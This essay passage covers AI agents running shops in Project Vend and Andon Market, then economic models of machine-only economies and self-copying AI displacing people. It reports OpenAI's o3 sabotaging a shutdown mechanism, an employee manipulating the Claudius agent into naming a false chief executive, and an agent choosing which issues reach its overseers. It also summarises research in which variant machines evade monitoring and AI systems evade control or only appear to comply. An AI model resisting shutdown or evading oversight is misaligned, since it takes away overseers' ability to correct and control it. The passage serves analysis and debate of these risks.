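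For now, the people who fund these businesses can decide when to close them. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that Andon Market had no customers and was losing money fast. Andon Labs can close the shop at any time, but if it closed after six months, it could owe up to $225,000 for the remaining 30 months of the lease.

Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that none of its agents had refused to be shut down. This is only mildly reassuring because the agents had few means of resisting. Hadfield and Koh cite a separate experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

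### AI chief executives

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, to set sales targets for Claudius and stop it from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message, it set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and miscalculated the amount still needed to reach it by about $64. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable despite Cash's management.

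Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Over several months, Andon Labs saw no agent overrule or sidestep its chief executive. But Fama and Jensen's separation between proposing and approving decisions protects a company only if the approver notices mistakes that the proposer missed, and two copies of one model are poorly suited to this.

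Cash also couldn't protect its own position. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to restore Cash.

Luna has a stronger claim to the title. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as effectively the shop's chief executive. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop, with a board of advisers at Andon Labs. It can't legally own the shop, but it is fair to say that it operated it. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day and consulting "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure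 about strategy.

This arrangement lets Luna choose many of the questions that reach its supervisors, so it would not alert them to a mistake if it was confident in its decision. Andon Labs has other ways to find such mistakes. It says it monitors every interaction, and it discussed staffing with Luna after the shop had too few workers for a busy weekend. The company hopes to need less of this oversight in future. The *Andon Labs* page on the website of Y Combinator, which backed the company, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

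Andon Labs decided to open the shop, chose its location and set how much money it could lose. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, already speaks of zero human "decision-makers", which is a reasonable description of how the shop orders candles but not of those earlier decisions.

If AI managers become more reliable than people, companies will have a reason to give them the final decision. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which several decision-makers handle the same decision in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce one. The last to decide should be whoever has the highest ratio of the probability of correcting an error to the probability of introducing one. Suppose a human manager corrects 60% of errors and introduces errors into 5% of good decisions, a ratio of 12, while an AI system corrects 50% and introduces errors into 10%, a ratio of 5. The human should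 decide last. If the AI system improves to 60% and 2%, its ratio rises to 30 and it should decide last.

The model covers decisions with a known right answer, such as whether an invoice is correct, but a company must also decide what its purpose is. If an AI system ran the battery company very well for a purpose its owners didn't share, the system's ratio would be excellent by its own standard, but the owners would still want the final say.

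### Why companies exist and what limits their size

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when prices could coordinate people working as independent traders. He answered that using a market has costs. The battery company could hire a different tester every morning, but each time it would have to find one, agree a price and settle who pays for damage. Keeping one tester on staff avoids most of this. A company should therefore keep growing until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from someone else.

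The economist Frank Knight noted in 1933 that the hope of monopoly profits gives every firm a strong incentive to keep expanding. Economists therefore had to explain why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. Hadfield and Koh argue that many of the obstacles to growth these economists identified seem specific to humans and may not apply to AI agents.

One obstacle is shirking, which large companies pay managers to watch for because most people would rather not work. Developers can try to design agents without that preference. In the vending trials, though, the agents' expensive fault was being too eager to please customers, and Andon Labs had to watch for that instead. AI may change what supervisors look for more than it reduces the need for supervisors.

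AI agents can also exchange complete records almost instantly, whereas a chief executive with 100,000 employees hears most news late and in summary. The nightly conversations between Cash and Claudius show that this speed isn't always useful.

The third is tacit knowledge, the skills that people can't fully put into words. An experienced battery tester may need years to train a successor. If an AI tester improves, the company can copy the improvement to all its other AI testers. Hadfield and Koh add that the work itself produces data for further improvement, so costs may keep falling as the company grows. Suppose the cost of a test falls by 10% each time the company doubles its total number of tests. If a test costs $10 after the first thousand, it would cost about $3.50 after a million, and a new competitor would struggle to catch up.

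Copying also spreads mistakes. Suppose a company has 20 depots, and each depot's human manager has a 5% chance every year of falling for a fraud that ruins the depot. On average the company loses one depot a year, and it will almost certainly never lose all 20 at once. If copies of one AI model run the depots and all fall for the same tricks, the average loss is the same, but each year there is a 5% chance of losing every depot. A careful owner might use several models, which would give up some of the advantages of copying, or keep the company smaller.

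AI should also make markets cheaper to use, which favours smaller companies. Suppose the battery company can organise a delivery itself for $100 or buy it from a haulier for $120, including the cost of finding the haulier and agreeing terms. At those prices it keeps its own lorries, but if AI cuts the cost of organising the delivery to $50 and the cost of buying it to $40, the company should sell them. Coase's reasoning therefore predicts larger companies only if AI lowers the cost of management by more than the cost of trade.

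Hadfield and Koh cite work by Haupt and colleagues, who found that AI systems cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other. But people also rely on reputation and shared norms to fill the gaps that every contract leaves. AI agents have little of either so far, and without reliable records, an agent might erase its bad history. Until such records exist, agents that belong to one company may work together more easily than agents that belong to strangers.

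### From many firms to a few

If management does become much cheaper, company sizes could change suddenly. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which each firm has a set of capabilities, such as battery chemistry or running a fleet of lorries. Firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. A broader set can give a firm an advantage in many markets, but it also makes the firm harder to organise. As AI lowers the cost of organising, the model economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that each operate across many industries.

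A much cruder calculation shows how a small change in costs can do this. Suppose 100 firms have one capability each. Each pair of capabilities within the same firm earns an extra $1 million a year but costs $1.1 million to coordinate, so no merger of any size is worthwhile. If the coordination cost falls by about 18%, to $0.9 million, each pair earns a net $100,000. Merging two firms gains only that amount, but merging all 100 creates 4,950 pairs and gains $495 million, so the specialists do best by combining into a single company.

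The jump is abrupt because the calculation treats every pair as alike. Battery chemistry probably goes better with electric cars than with hairdressing, so some firms would merge early and others late or never. The calculation also assumes that firms must merge to gain from combining their capabilities. If AI made contracts cheap enough, two specialists might get most of the extra $1 million by working together and have little reason to merge. Competition authorities could also block the mergers.

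The vending trials provide little evidence about any of this. Their agents struggled to coordinate a few offices, and the business had only one fridge and no departments to combine. The model's main practical lesson is that if the size of companies changes suddenly, a regulator who waits for firms to broaden gradually may see almost nothing until most of the change has happened.

### Would the word "firm" still mean anything?

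Coase's distinction between giving orders and trading at prices could become hard to apply. A thousand legally separate companies that all ran on copies of one AI model with the same goal would in effect have one management. A single company, meanwhile, might run an internal market in which its agents bid against one another for electricity and lorries. The number of firms would then be a poor measure of the number of independent decision-makers.

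The legal boundary would still matter, because it determines whose assets can be used to pay a debt. If the battery company moved its testing into a separate company with no money and a fire there burned down a neighbour's house, the neighbour would get little compensation. The original company would usually not be liable, even if the same AI system ran both. An AI system that could set up companies in minutes could create a new one for every risky job. To prevent this, courts would have to look at who made the decisions, as they sometimes already do when a parent company uses an empty subsidiary to avoid liability.

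The boundary also protects secrets. Hadfield and Koh argue that regulators can't test the most advanced AI models the way they can crash-test a car, without seeing how it was designed, because outsiders can't afford to reproduce the models and need to know about their data and training to evaluate them. The same problem would arise with a company run by such a model. Its accounts and contracts would show what it had done, but the reasons for its actions would lie in a model that probably belonged to another company, which could claim them as trade secrets.

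## Could an economy keep going without human buyers or workers?

The vending machines, the shop and the café all depended on human customers for their income. Many people conclude that a whole economy must work the same way, because firms that had dismissed every worker would have nobody left to sell to. A reader put this objection to the researcher Damon Binder, whose *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. If the economy doubled every month, the reader asked, "who is buying a car every other day?"

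Firms are buyers too. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) counts 18% of American spending in 2018 as investment, which paid for machines, buildings and software that most households never touch. But firms usually invest because they expect to sell something to a household later. The objection to an economy without human buyers is that this investment could not go on forever if no household ever bought what it helped produce.

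### A steel firm and a robot firm

Alexander described on Slate Star Codex how an economy might keep going without human buyers or workers. In his example, one company uses mining robots to produce steel, and another uses steel to build mining robots. Each will accept the other's product as payment if the price is low enough. The two could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and mining robots, whether or not anyone else wanted either.

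To illustrate how a loop might form by accident, Alexander mentioned two pricing algorithms that raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. This shows that programs can respond to each other's prices until the result makes no sense to a person. It doesn't show that they could sustain production, because raising a price requires no raw materials.

The economist Robert Murphy replied to Alexander in FEE's *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), an article for a free-market think tank. He made three objections to the loop:

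- Robots and steel can't reproduce each other forever without losses or outside inputs, because that would violate the laws of thermodynamics.
- Both firms could survive only if a unit of steel always had the same value as a unit of robots, so the loop would earn no return.
- Steel comes from iron ore, and people can own the ore.

Murphy called the first two objections "mere quibbles" and the third the real difficulty. The first objection is correct that Alexander's story leaves out ore and energy, which a real loop would have to take from outside, but this does little to weaken the scenario. A forest also turns trees into more trees, using sunlight, water and minerals, and this breaks no law of physics.

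### Can the loop earn a return?

The second objection is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose one robot makes 8 tonnes of steel in one period and wears out in the process. Making a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel and one period. Assume for now that ore and energy are free.

The steel firm starts with 1 robot, and the robot firm with 4 tonnes of steel. One period later, the steel firm has 8 tonnes of steel and the robot firm has 2 robots. They swap everything at 4 tonnes per robot, so each starts the next period with twice as much as before. After ten periods they have 1,024 robots and 4,096 tonnes of steel, without any person having bought anything.

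Both firms earn a return of 100% per period. The steel firm gives up 4 tonnes of steel for a robot and gets 8 tonnes from it. The robot firm turns 2 tonnes into a robot worth 4 tonnes. Murphy was right that the steel price of robots can stay the same forever, but that doesn't make the return zero. Someone who lends a tonne of steel today can ask for 2 tonnes next period, because the borrower can produce that much with it.

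The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, worked out the general case, which he had first presented at Princeton in 1932. His economy has any number of goods and any number of processes that turn some goods into others. Process i uses up a quantity a_ij of good j and produces a quantity b_ij. The unknowns are the scale x_i of each process, the price y_j of each good, the factor α by which the economy expands each period, and the factor β by which an investment grows. A solution has to satisfy two conditions:

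α Σ_i a_ij x_i ≤ Σ_i b_ij x_i, for every good j

β Σ_j a_ij y_j ≥ Σ_j b_ij y_j, for every process i

The first condition means that firms can't use more of a good next period than they make in this one. The second means that no process can earn more than the going rate of return, since otherwise everyone would switch to it. Von Neumann also required that goods in surplus have a price of zero and that nobody run a process that makes a loss. He proved that a solution always exists and that α equals β, so the growth rate equals the rate of return.

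For the steel and robot firms, let p be the price of a robot in tonnes of steel. Steel-making multiplies an investment by 8/p, and robot-making multiplies it by p/2. The two factors are equal, at 2, when p is 4. At a price of 5, making robots would return 150% and making steel only 60%, so investors would build more robots until the price fell.

Murphy's zero return occurs only with one particular technology. If each robot made 2 tonnes of steel instead of 8, the loop would only replace what it used up. If each robot made 1 tonne, the loop would shrink by 29% per period. Von Neumann allowed for this, noting that the available processes "may really be unproductive". Whether a loop of firms can grow therefore depends on engineering, not on whether a person buys the output.

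Vienneau (2014), in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, considers an economy where wages are zero and robots make robots. Its rate of profit still has an upper limit, because production uses up goods that other firms had to make. This limit equals von Neumann's maximum rate of growth.

### Prices without people

Murphy also made a broader argument from the Austrian school of economics. Land that can grow grapes is expensive because wine is expensive, and wine is expensive because people enjoy drinking it. If all prices depend on what final customers want in this way, an economy without people would have nothing to base its prices on.

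Von Neumann's model is a counterexample to the general claim, though the account works well for vineyards. His workers consume only the necessities of life, and in the model these are one more input, much like fuel. Firms reinvest everything else. The robot in the example is worth 4 tonnes of steel because of what it can produce and what it costs to make, even though no one enjoys the robot or its output.

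Murphy preferred "customer" to "consumer", because charities and religious bodies also buy things without consuming them for personal satisfaction. By that standard, the robot firm is the steel firm's customer. One could still object, as Alexander did, that prices in such an economy don't measure anything worth having.

### Who owns the ore?

Von Neumann's model does not resolve the third objection, because he assumed that natural resources and labour could expand without limit. In the example, ore and energy were free.

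Suppose instead that a woman owns the only iron mine and charges for ore in steel. If she takes 4 of every 8 tonnes of steel, the two firms can grow by only 41% per period instead of 100%. If she takes 6, they stop growing, and if she takes 7, they shrink. She can therefore claim up to three quarters of the steel without making the firms shrink, and she can stop them by refusing to sell ore.

Her position is weaker if other people own mines too, since they would compete to sell ore and drive the price down. It lasts only as long as she keeps the mine. Murphy concluded that the machines would control only the resources they had acquired "by providing goods and services to the original (human) owners". People could lose control this way without anyone breaking the law, although Murphy's conclusion is meant to be reassuring. If AI systems can hold wealth through companies, they can offer to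 buy the mine, and each such sale leaves people as a whole with less.

Murphy proposes assigning ownership of resources that nobody owns yet. For example, if people were bothered by robots filling up the solar system, they could create property rights in segments of space. But a title to part of the asteroid belt is only useful if somebody can enforce it against the machines already there.

### Korinek's economy of people and machines

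*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) describes a machine-only economy and makes its dependence on scarce resources explicit. In the paper's model, the numbers of both people and machines can change. Either group grows when it absorbs more output than it needs for upkeep and shrinks when it absorbs less.

Output depends on the labour of both groups and on something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. The two groups then divide the output between them:

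(what people absorb) + (what machines absorb) = output

The first term in this equation, the amount people absorb, can be zero. Every good would still have a buyer if machines absorbed all the output. Korinek therefore calls it a fallacy that the economy needs humans to provide demand.

A simple version of the model shows why the two groups compete. Let H be the number of people, M the number of machines and T the amount of land. Each machine does the work of four people, and every person and every machine needs one unit of output per period for upkeep. Suppose output is

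Y = √(T × (H + 4M))

With 300 units of land, these populations can all sustain themselves:

| People | Machines | Output | Share of land rent that goes to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 300 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 600 | 100% |
| 300 | 600 | 900 | 56% |
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0% |

The first 200 machines allow the land to support 100 more people, because they produce more than their own upkeep. After that, each extra machine uses more output than it adds, so the number of people has to fall. Korinek's frontier is the set of combinations of people and machines in which neither group could grow without the other shrinking. Here it runs from the second row of the table to the last.

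The last column comes from assuming that human and machine workers earn what they add to output and that landowners get the rest. With 400 people and 200 machines, people's wages total 100 units, a quarter of what they need to survive. The other 300 units are rent from land they own. If machines owned the land instead, people could not live on their wages. In the machine-only economy of the last row, a person looking for work would earn an eighth of what they need to survive.

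The two populations compete because the supply of land, T, is fixed. If T could double whenever both populations doubled, output would double too, and neither group would need to displace the other. This is essentially von Neumann's assumption. Both models allow machines to be each other's customers, but they differ on whether enough land remains for people.

Korinek also shows that if machines keep getting more productive, people's wages and numbers fall towards zero in the long run unless at least one of three conditions holds: people keep all the property, so that machines get only their upkeep; the resources that people need are of no use to machines; or human labour remains essential for something that machines can't do without. Horses met none of these conditions. In his 2019 slides, Korinek notes that people and horses lived in symbiosis for centuries until tractors made horses useless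 on farms. The number of horses then fell, since they owned no land to live on.

The comparison assumes that population rises to absorb all spare output, which doesn't fit many rich countries well, because people there have had fewer children as they have become wealthier. A given piece of land could support fewer people at a higher standard of living. This weakens the table as a forecast of numbers, but people would still need land and energy that machines could also use. The more serious problem is that the model's machines maintain themselves with a single all-purpose good, while a real machine needs thousands of particular parts, each of which a person or another machine has to make.

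### Closure

Engineers say a production system has closure if it can make everything it needs to run, repair and copy itself. NASA studied the problem at a summer workshop in 1980, and Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The book's chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) proposes an automated factory on the Moon that could mine its own materials and build duplicates of itself, which could then do the same.

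A rigorous proof that a factory can make all its own parts would need a list of every part, down to the screws, washers and springs, and a machine on site that could make each of them in sufficient numbers. Showing that the factory can make steel, glass and silicon isn't enough. In *Self-replicating systems*, two other NASA engineers, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, also identified closure and the production of universal parts as problems. They outlined a 20-year development programme, but nobody has yet built such a factory.

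An economy that is nearly closed, meaning it makes almost everything it needs, can still be limited by the little it imports. Imagine a 100-tonne factory that copies itself every year, as do its copies. It makes everything for each copy except one tonne of computer chips, which it imports from Earth, so by weight it is 99% closed. The factories together need 1 tonne of chips in the first year, 2 in the second and 64 in the seventh. If the supplier can send only 50 tonnes a year, the factories can add no more than 50 copies a year from then on, however good they are at making everything else. The supplier could also stop the growth completely by sending no chips.

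A lunar factory has to be small and self-contained, whereas an economy on Earth can spread the work over millions of sites. Today's world economy as a whole is also self-contained, since its only outside input is sunlight, but it depends on people. An economy run by AI systems would have to replace them in at least five areas.

**Energy.** Data centres, smelters and robots need power, so the economy can't grow much faster than its power supply. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do enormous damage to the climate. Solar panels with batteries and nuclear plants could replace both, though they need more equipment to produce the same energy.

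Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is harder to supply. The ore mined for copper contained about 2% of the metal in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large as today's, each tonne of newly mined copper might take 3.3 times as much equipment. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound up in the minerals of ordinary rock and could take hundreds of times as much energy to extract. Copper scarcity is less of a threat because aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

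Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* argued that semiconductors would be the main obstacle because their supply chain is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. His reply addresses the cost of chips better than it addresses whether the economy could make everything it needs. His data group millions of products into about 400 industries, so the averages might not show that a chip plant depends on one irreplaceable machine. He conceded that he might have missed a bottleneck within a larger industry.

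Someone has to assemble robots and make their parts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, finds that cameras, batteries and bearings are abundant. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 a year, around 30 times as many as they built in 2025.

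An economy without human workers would have to maintain and replace its own equipment. Industrial equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value each year, and buildings lose 2 to 4%. At 15% a year, an economy that couldn't replace its equipment would lose half of it in a little over four years. The actual loss would probably be slower, because some of the measured decline comes from equipment going out of date rather than wearing out. Even so, if robots could build a power station but not maintain it, people would still be needed regularly for repairs.

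### How fast could robot industry copy itself?

Binder's estimates apply von Neumann's calculation to real industries. He started with American government tables of what each industry buys from every other industry. He added data on how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out, then replaced human workers with robots and computing power. He assumed that each robot body costs $30,000 and that technology otherwise stays the same. The economy grows fastest when it has much more machinery and metal than today's economy and far fewer consumer services.

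Construction time matters a great deal at these speeds. If an economy doubles in ten months, materials tied up in a two-year building project could have more than doubled in that time. The main estimates therefore allow for delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and for poorer mines.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* allows for manufacturers adapting their methods to robots, for instance by putting up cheaper buildings that don't last as long. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) summarises the whole argument for a general audience and adds an estimate for an economy that consumes half of what it makes.

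| Estimate | Main assumption | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* | All output reinvested, factories at emergency hours | 1.2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* | All output reinvested, factories never stop | 9 months |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* | Production methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months |
| Binder | Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
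| Binder | No fossil fuels, today's costs | Nearly 2 years |

These are upper limits for an economy that already has the right mix of factories and needs no people, so they wouldn't apply as soon as suitable AI appeared. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, the existing economy has to provide the first automated factories by diverting some of its output to them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* explains that a slow industry can limit the growth of the whole economy, because the time its equipment takes to pay for itself sets a ceiling on that growth.

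Denain and Rivière start from actual production instead. They estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. That growth rate is a weak basis for a forecast because most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Industrial robot arms are a more mature product. Manufacturers built about 570,000 of them in 2025, and output takes around eight years to double.

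Denain and Rivière think that if demand for useful robots suddenly soared at the end of 2027, makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually more than two years in the West. Their production estimates mostly leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary engineers and managers are in charge. The estimates therefore cover how fast people could build the first generation of robots, while Binder describes how fast the robots might multiply after that.

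Neither set of figures shows how likely any of this is. The person who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about its probability. Binder's calculation assumes full automation, and nobody has demonstrated closure. His figures are more useful as evidence that a closed machine economy would not necessarily be sluggish.

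### The step that still needs a person

Until closure is complete, people have power over the economy even if they own nothing. As in the task-based growth model, the tasks that people still do limit total output, however many machines the economy adds. The economists Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit the rest "weak links". If only one weak link remains and people do that task, the machines still can't keep the economy running without them.

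Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would do little to slow growth. If 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, each task has 5 workers. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, all 100 workers can move to the last one, and output can grow 20-fold before the economy runs short of people. This assumes that all the workers can learn the remaining task. They could learn to pack boxes, but learning to repair the machines that print computer chips might take years.

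Even if Binder is right about growth, the workers could have more bargaining power than before. Output is now 20 times as large, and all of it depends on their work. If one worker in 100 stops, the economy loses 1% of its output, which equals 20% of what it originally produced. The people who do a task can therefore have a great deal of power even if the task has little effect on how fast the economy grows.

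The power of the remaining human workers depends on how soon a stoppage would cause serious damage and how soon AI systems could take over the work. Suppose only people replace worn-out equipment, and they stop. If 15% of the remaining equipment wears out each year, the economy would lose 28% of its equipment in two years. If AI systems could learn the work in that time, they could accept the loss and carry on. But if people operate the power grid, a stoppage could shut down factories within minutes, and the AI systems would have to negotiate at once or already have a replacement ready. Stockpiles would give AI systems more time to learn the work, so an AI system that expected a dispute over chips would have reason to store several years' supply.

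The power also belongs only to people who do the essential work and can act together. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories producing 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, not counting the many more at suppliers. If those were the last indispensable workers, they could stop robot production by striking, but billions of other people could make no comparable threat. The staff might use their position to help everyone, or they might accept very high pay instead. Korinek's third condition has the same weakness, because human labour could remain essential to machines even if only a few people did it.

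High pay would also give firms a reason to automate the essential step. In the steel and robot example, suppose only people can inspect finished robots, and they charge 6 tonnes of steel for each one. A robot then costs 8 tonnes instead of 2. Since a robot makes only 8 tonnes of steel in its lifetime, the firms stop growing. A machine that could do the inspection for nothing would restore growth of 100% per period, so the firms would spend heavily to develop one, and the inspectors could lose their bargaining power without ever agreeing to give it up. The owner of the mine doesn't face this danger, because nobody can invent a way to make steel without iron, though she could still lose her position by selling the mine or having it taken from her.

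## Would competition keep AI production serving people?

Even if machine firms could keep growing without human buyers, that wouldn't explain why firms that people own would stop serving people. Competition normally prevents this, because a firm that builds robots nobody wants loses money, and a rival that makes something people will pay for takes its place. Economists have a theorem to this effect, the first welfare theorem. In a competitive market where everyone takes prices as given, no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) asked whether the theorem still holds when machines copy themselves, using the model of "mutant" machines that Hadfield and Koh summarise.

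### An economy of self-copying machines

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity, and a consumption good that stands for everything people want. Hardware and electricity together produce output, which can become either new hardware or consumption goods. Hardware lasts one generation, so an economy with H units must make H new ones just to stand still. People can consume

C = F(H, E) − H

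Here F is total output and E is the electricity supply, which never changes. The model assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling both hardware and electricity doubles output.

People own the firms and the electricity. They also decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug any machine. The software controls only how each machine's output is split. Each machine first makes h copies of itself, including the software, and turns the rest into consumption goods.

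For example, suppose F = 4HE/(H + E) and E = 1. This formula does not meet one technical condition in the paper, that the first small amount of hardware is almost infinitely productive, but the results below still hold.

| Hardware | Output | Needed to replace hardware | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one unit of hardware. A machine then uses one unit of electricity to make one copy of itself and one unit of consumption goods, which pays for the electricity. With three units of hardware, output is 50% higher, but people get nothing.

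### What buyers know about the software

Suppose a copying error produces a variant that makes 1.1 copies of itself instead of one. With the same electricity, it has only 0.9 units left for people.

If the software is transparent, buyers can pay different prices for different machines. Ely and Szentes prove that some set of prices then keeps the efficient economy stable, meaning that no small group of variants can outgrow the normal machines. At those prices, buyers pay nothing for a machine that makes more than one copy. The variant's owner would earn 0.9 from consumption goods and owe 1 for electricity, and so would leave it unplugged. Transparency doesn't guarantee these prices, though. If buyers paid 1 for every machine regardless of its software, the variant's owner would break even and have no reason to unplug it.

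If the software is opaque, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity. The variant's numbers grow by 10% a generation, so variants that started as one machine in a million would match the normal machines in number after about 145 generations. A variant that made 1.2 copies could then outgrow those, and so on. This stops only when there are so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to make one copy, which in the example happens at three units of hardware. Ely and Szentes prove that this machine-only economy is the only stable outcome when software is opaque.

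In this outcome, people keep all their legal rights and own all the firms and electricity. No machine owns anything, breaks a law or resists being unplugged. Yet the economy no longer serves people, and electricity has a price of zero because nobody can use it to make anything people want. Unplugging some of the machines wouldn't help, since the rest would use the extra electricity to make more copies. People would need machines with different software, but the model assumes that they can't rewrite it.

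### Why prices miss small deviations

The third case, which Ely and Szentes consider the most realistic, lies between these two. Before buying a machine, buyers see a report of how many copies its parent made, with an error of up to *a* in either direction. A normal machine makes one copy, so buyers pay the usual price after any report up to 1 + *a* and can identify a variant from any higher report.

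Ely and Szentes make the test as hard as possible for the variant by supposing that buyers destroy all its copies whenever a report exposes it. If G(x) is the probability that the error is no more than x, a variant that makes h copies leaves this many survivors on average:

h × G(1 + a − h)

Suppose that errors never exceed 0.1, and that they become steadily rarer towards that limit.

| Copies the machine makes | Chance that the report exposes it | Average number of surviving copies |
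|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |

The two variants that make more copies die out, but the one that makes 1.01 copies grows by about half a percent a generation. Halving a deviation halves the advantage but cuts the risk of exposure to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always succeeds. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless transparency is perfect, the machine-only economy is the only stable outcome, however accurate the reports are.

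This proof depends on the largest errors being vanishingly rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, reports would expose the 1.01 variant 5% of the time, so it would leave only 0.96 copies on average. A test whose errors stopped abruptly at a known limit could therefore protect people, but real measurement errors seldom do.

The result also concerns only where the economy can settle, not how long it takes to get there. In the example, the fastest-growing variant would need about 2,800 generations to go from one machine in a million to half of them. If the reports were ten times as accurate, it would need about 276,000. Accurate monitoring might not preserve the efficient economy indefinitely, but it could greatly delay its loss.

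### Repairs, records and contracts

In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the paper as a formal model of claims that people had mostly made in words, and suggested changes. One was to drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. The machines would then stop multiplying sooner, but this alone wouldn't bring consumption back, because they could still be using all their output to replace themselves, whatever number they settled at.

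Cowen also wanted to see variants that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people, since these might keep one another's numbers down. But variants in the existing model already displace normal machines, which is how people lose their consumption goods. The variants Cowen proposed would therefore help people only if they hurt other variants more than they hurt normal machines.

His most promising suggestion was to allow a wider range of contracts between people and machines. As he reads the model, people can only destroy the variants they detect. If machines cared only about their average gain, people could demand a fixed quantity of consumption goods and let the machines keep the rest. That might work with an AI agent that pursues goals and understands the offer, but the machines in the model follow a fixed rule, so no offer would change what they do. Buyers could instead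 make a contract with the seller, such as by withholding part of the price until they see reports on several later generations.

Keeping records of which machines share an ancestor would help too. In the model, a machine's price depends on a single report. With these records, buyers could average 400 reports and reduce the typical error in the example from about 0.04 to 0.002. An excess of 0.01 copies would then be easy to spot.

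Exact copying is the easiest assumption to break in practice. Today, people usually install software on new computers from a stored original, and firms in the model could do the same. Suppose they wiped a random 1% of new machines in each generation and reinstalled the original software. The variant that makes 1.01 copies would then leave only 0.995 copies and die out. Random reinstallation removes small deviations even if nobody knows which machines are faulty. Combined with monitoring, which catches large deviations, it keeps the efficient economy stable in this example.

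Random repair works only if the original software is trustworthy and someone actually reinstalls it. Ely and Szentes defend their assumption by pointing out that developers already use AI to train AI. If AI systems wrote the software that firms installed, an error in the stored original would reach every repaired machine. Variants that could avoid repair would also have an advantage. Lo and Zhao (2026) study a related model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* and find that when people's checks are imperfect, heavy penalties can favour AI systems that evade control or only appear to comply.

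### Wild animals or livestock?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the broader argument that evolution would turn AI against people's interests. He argues that the features people and companies copy most are likely to produce AI systems that are dangerous to humans. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also sets out: individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI products meet all three. Hendrycks expects, for example, that an agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law will outperform one instructed never to break it, because the first has more options.

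Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that people, at least early on, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that few employers look for ruthless assistants. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, develop this objection into a full reply to Hendrycks. They note that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by deciding which ones reproduce. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection in the wild.

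They don't claim that breeding makes anything safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. They also don't think that market competition must erode safety. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators cared about crashes. But crashes are easy to see, while the variants that succeed in Ely and Szentes's model differ too little from normal machines for buyers to notice. Competition helps people only with the qualities they can observe or control in some other way.

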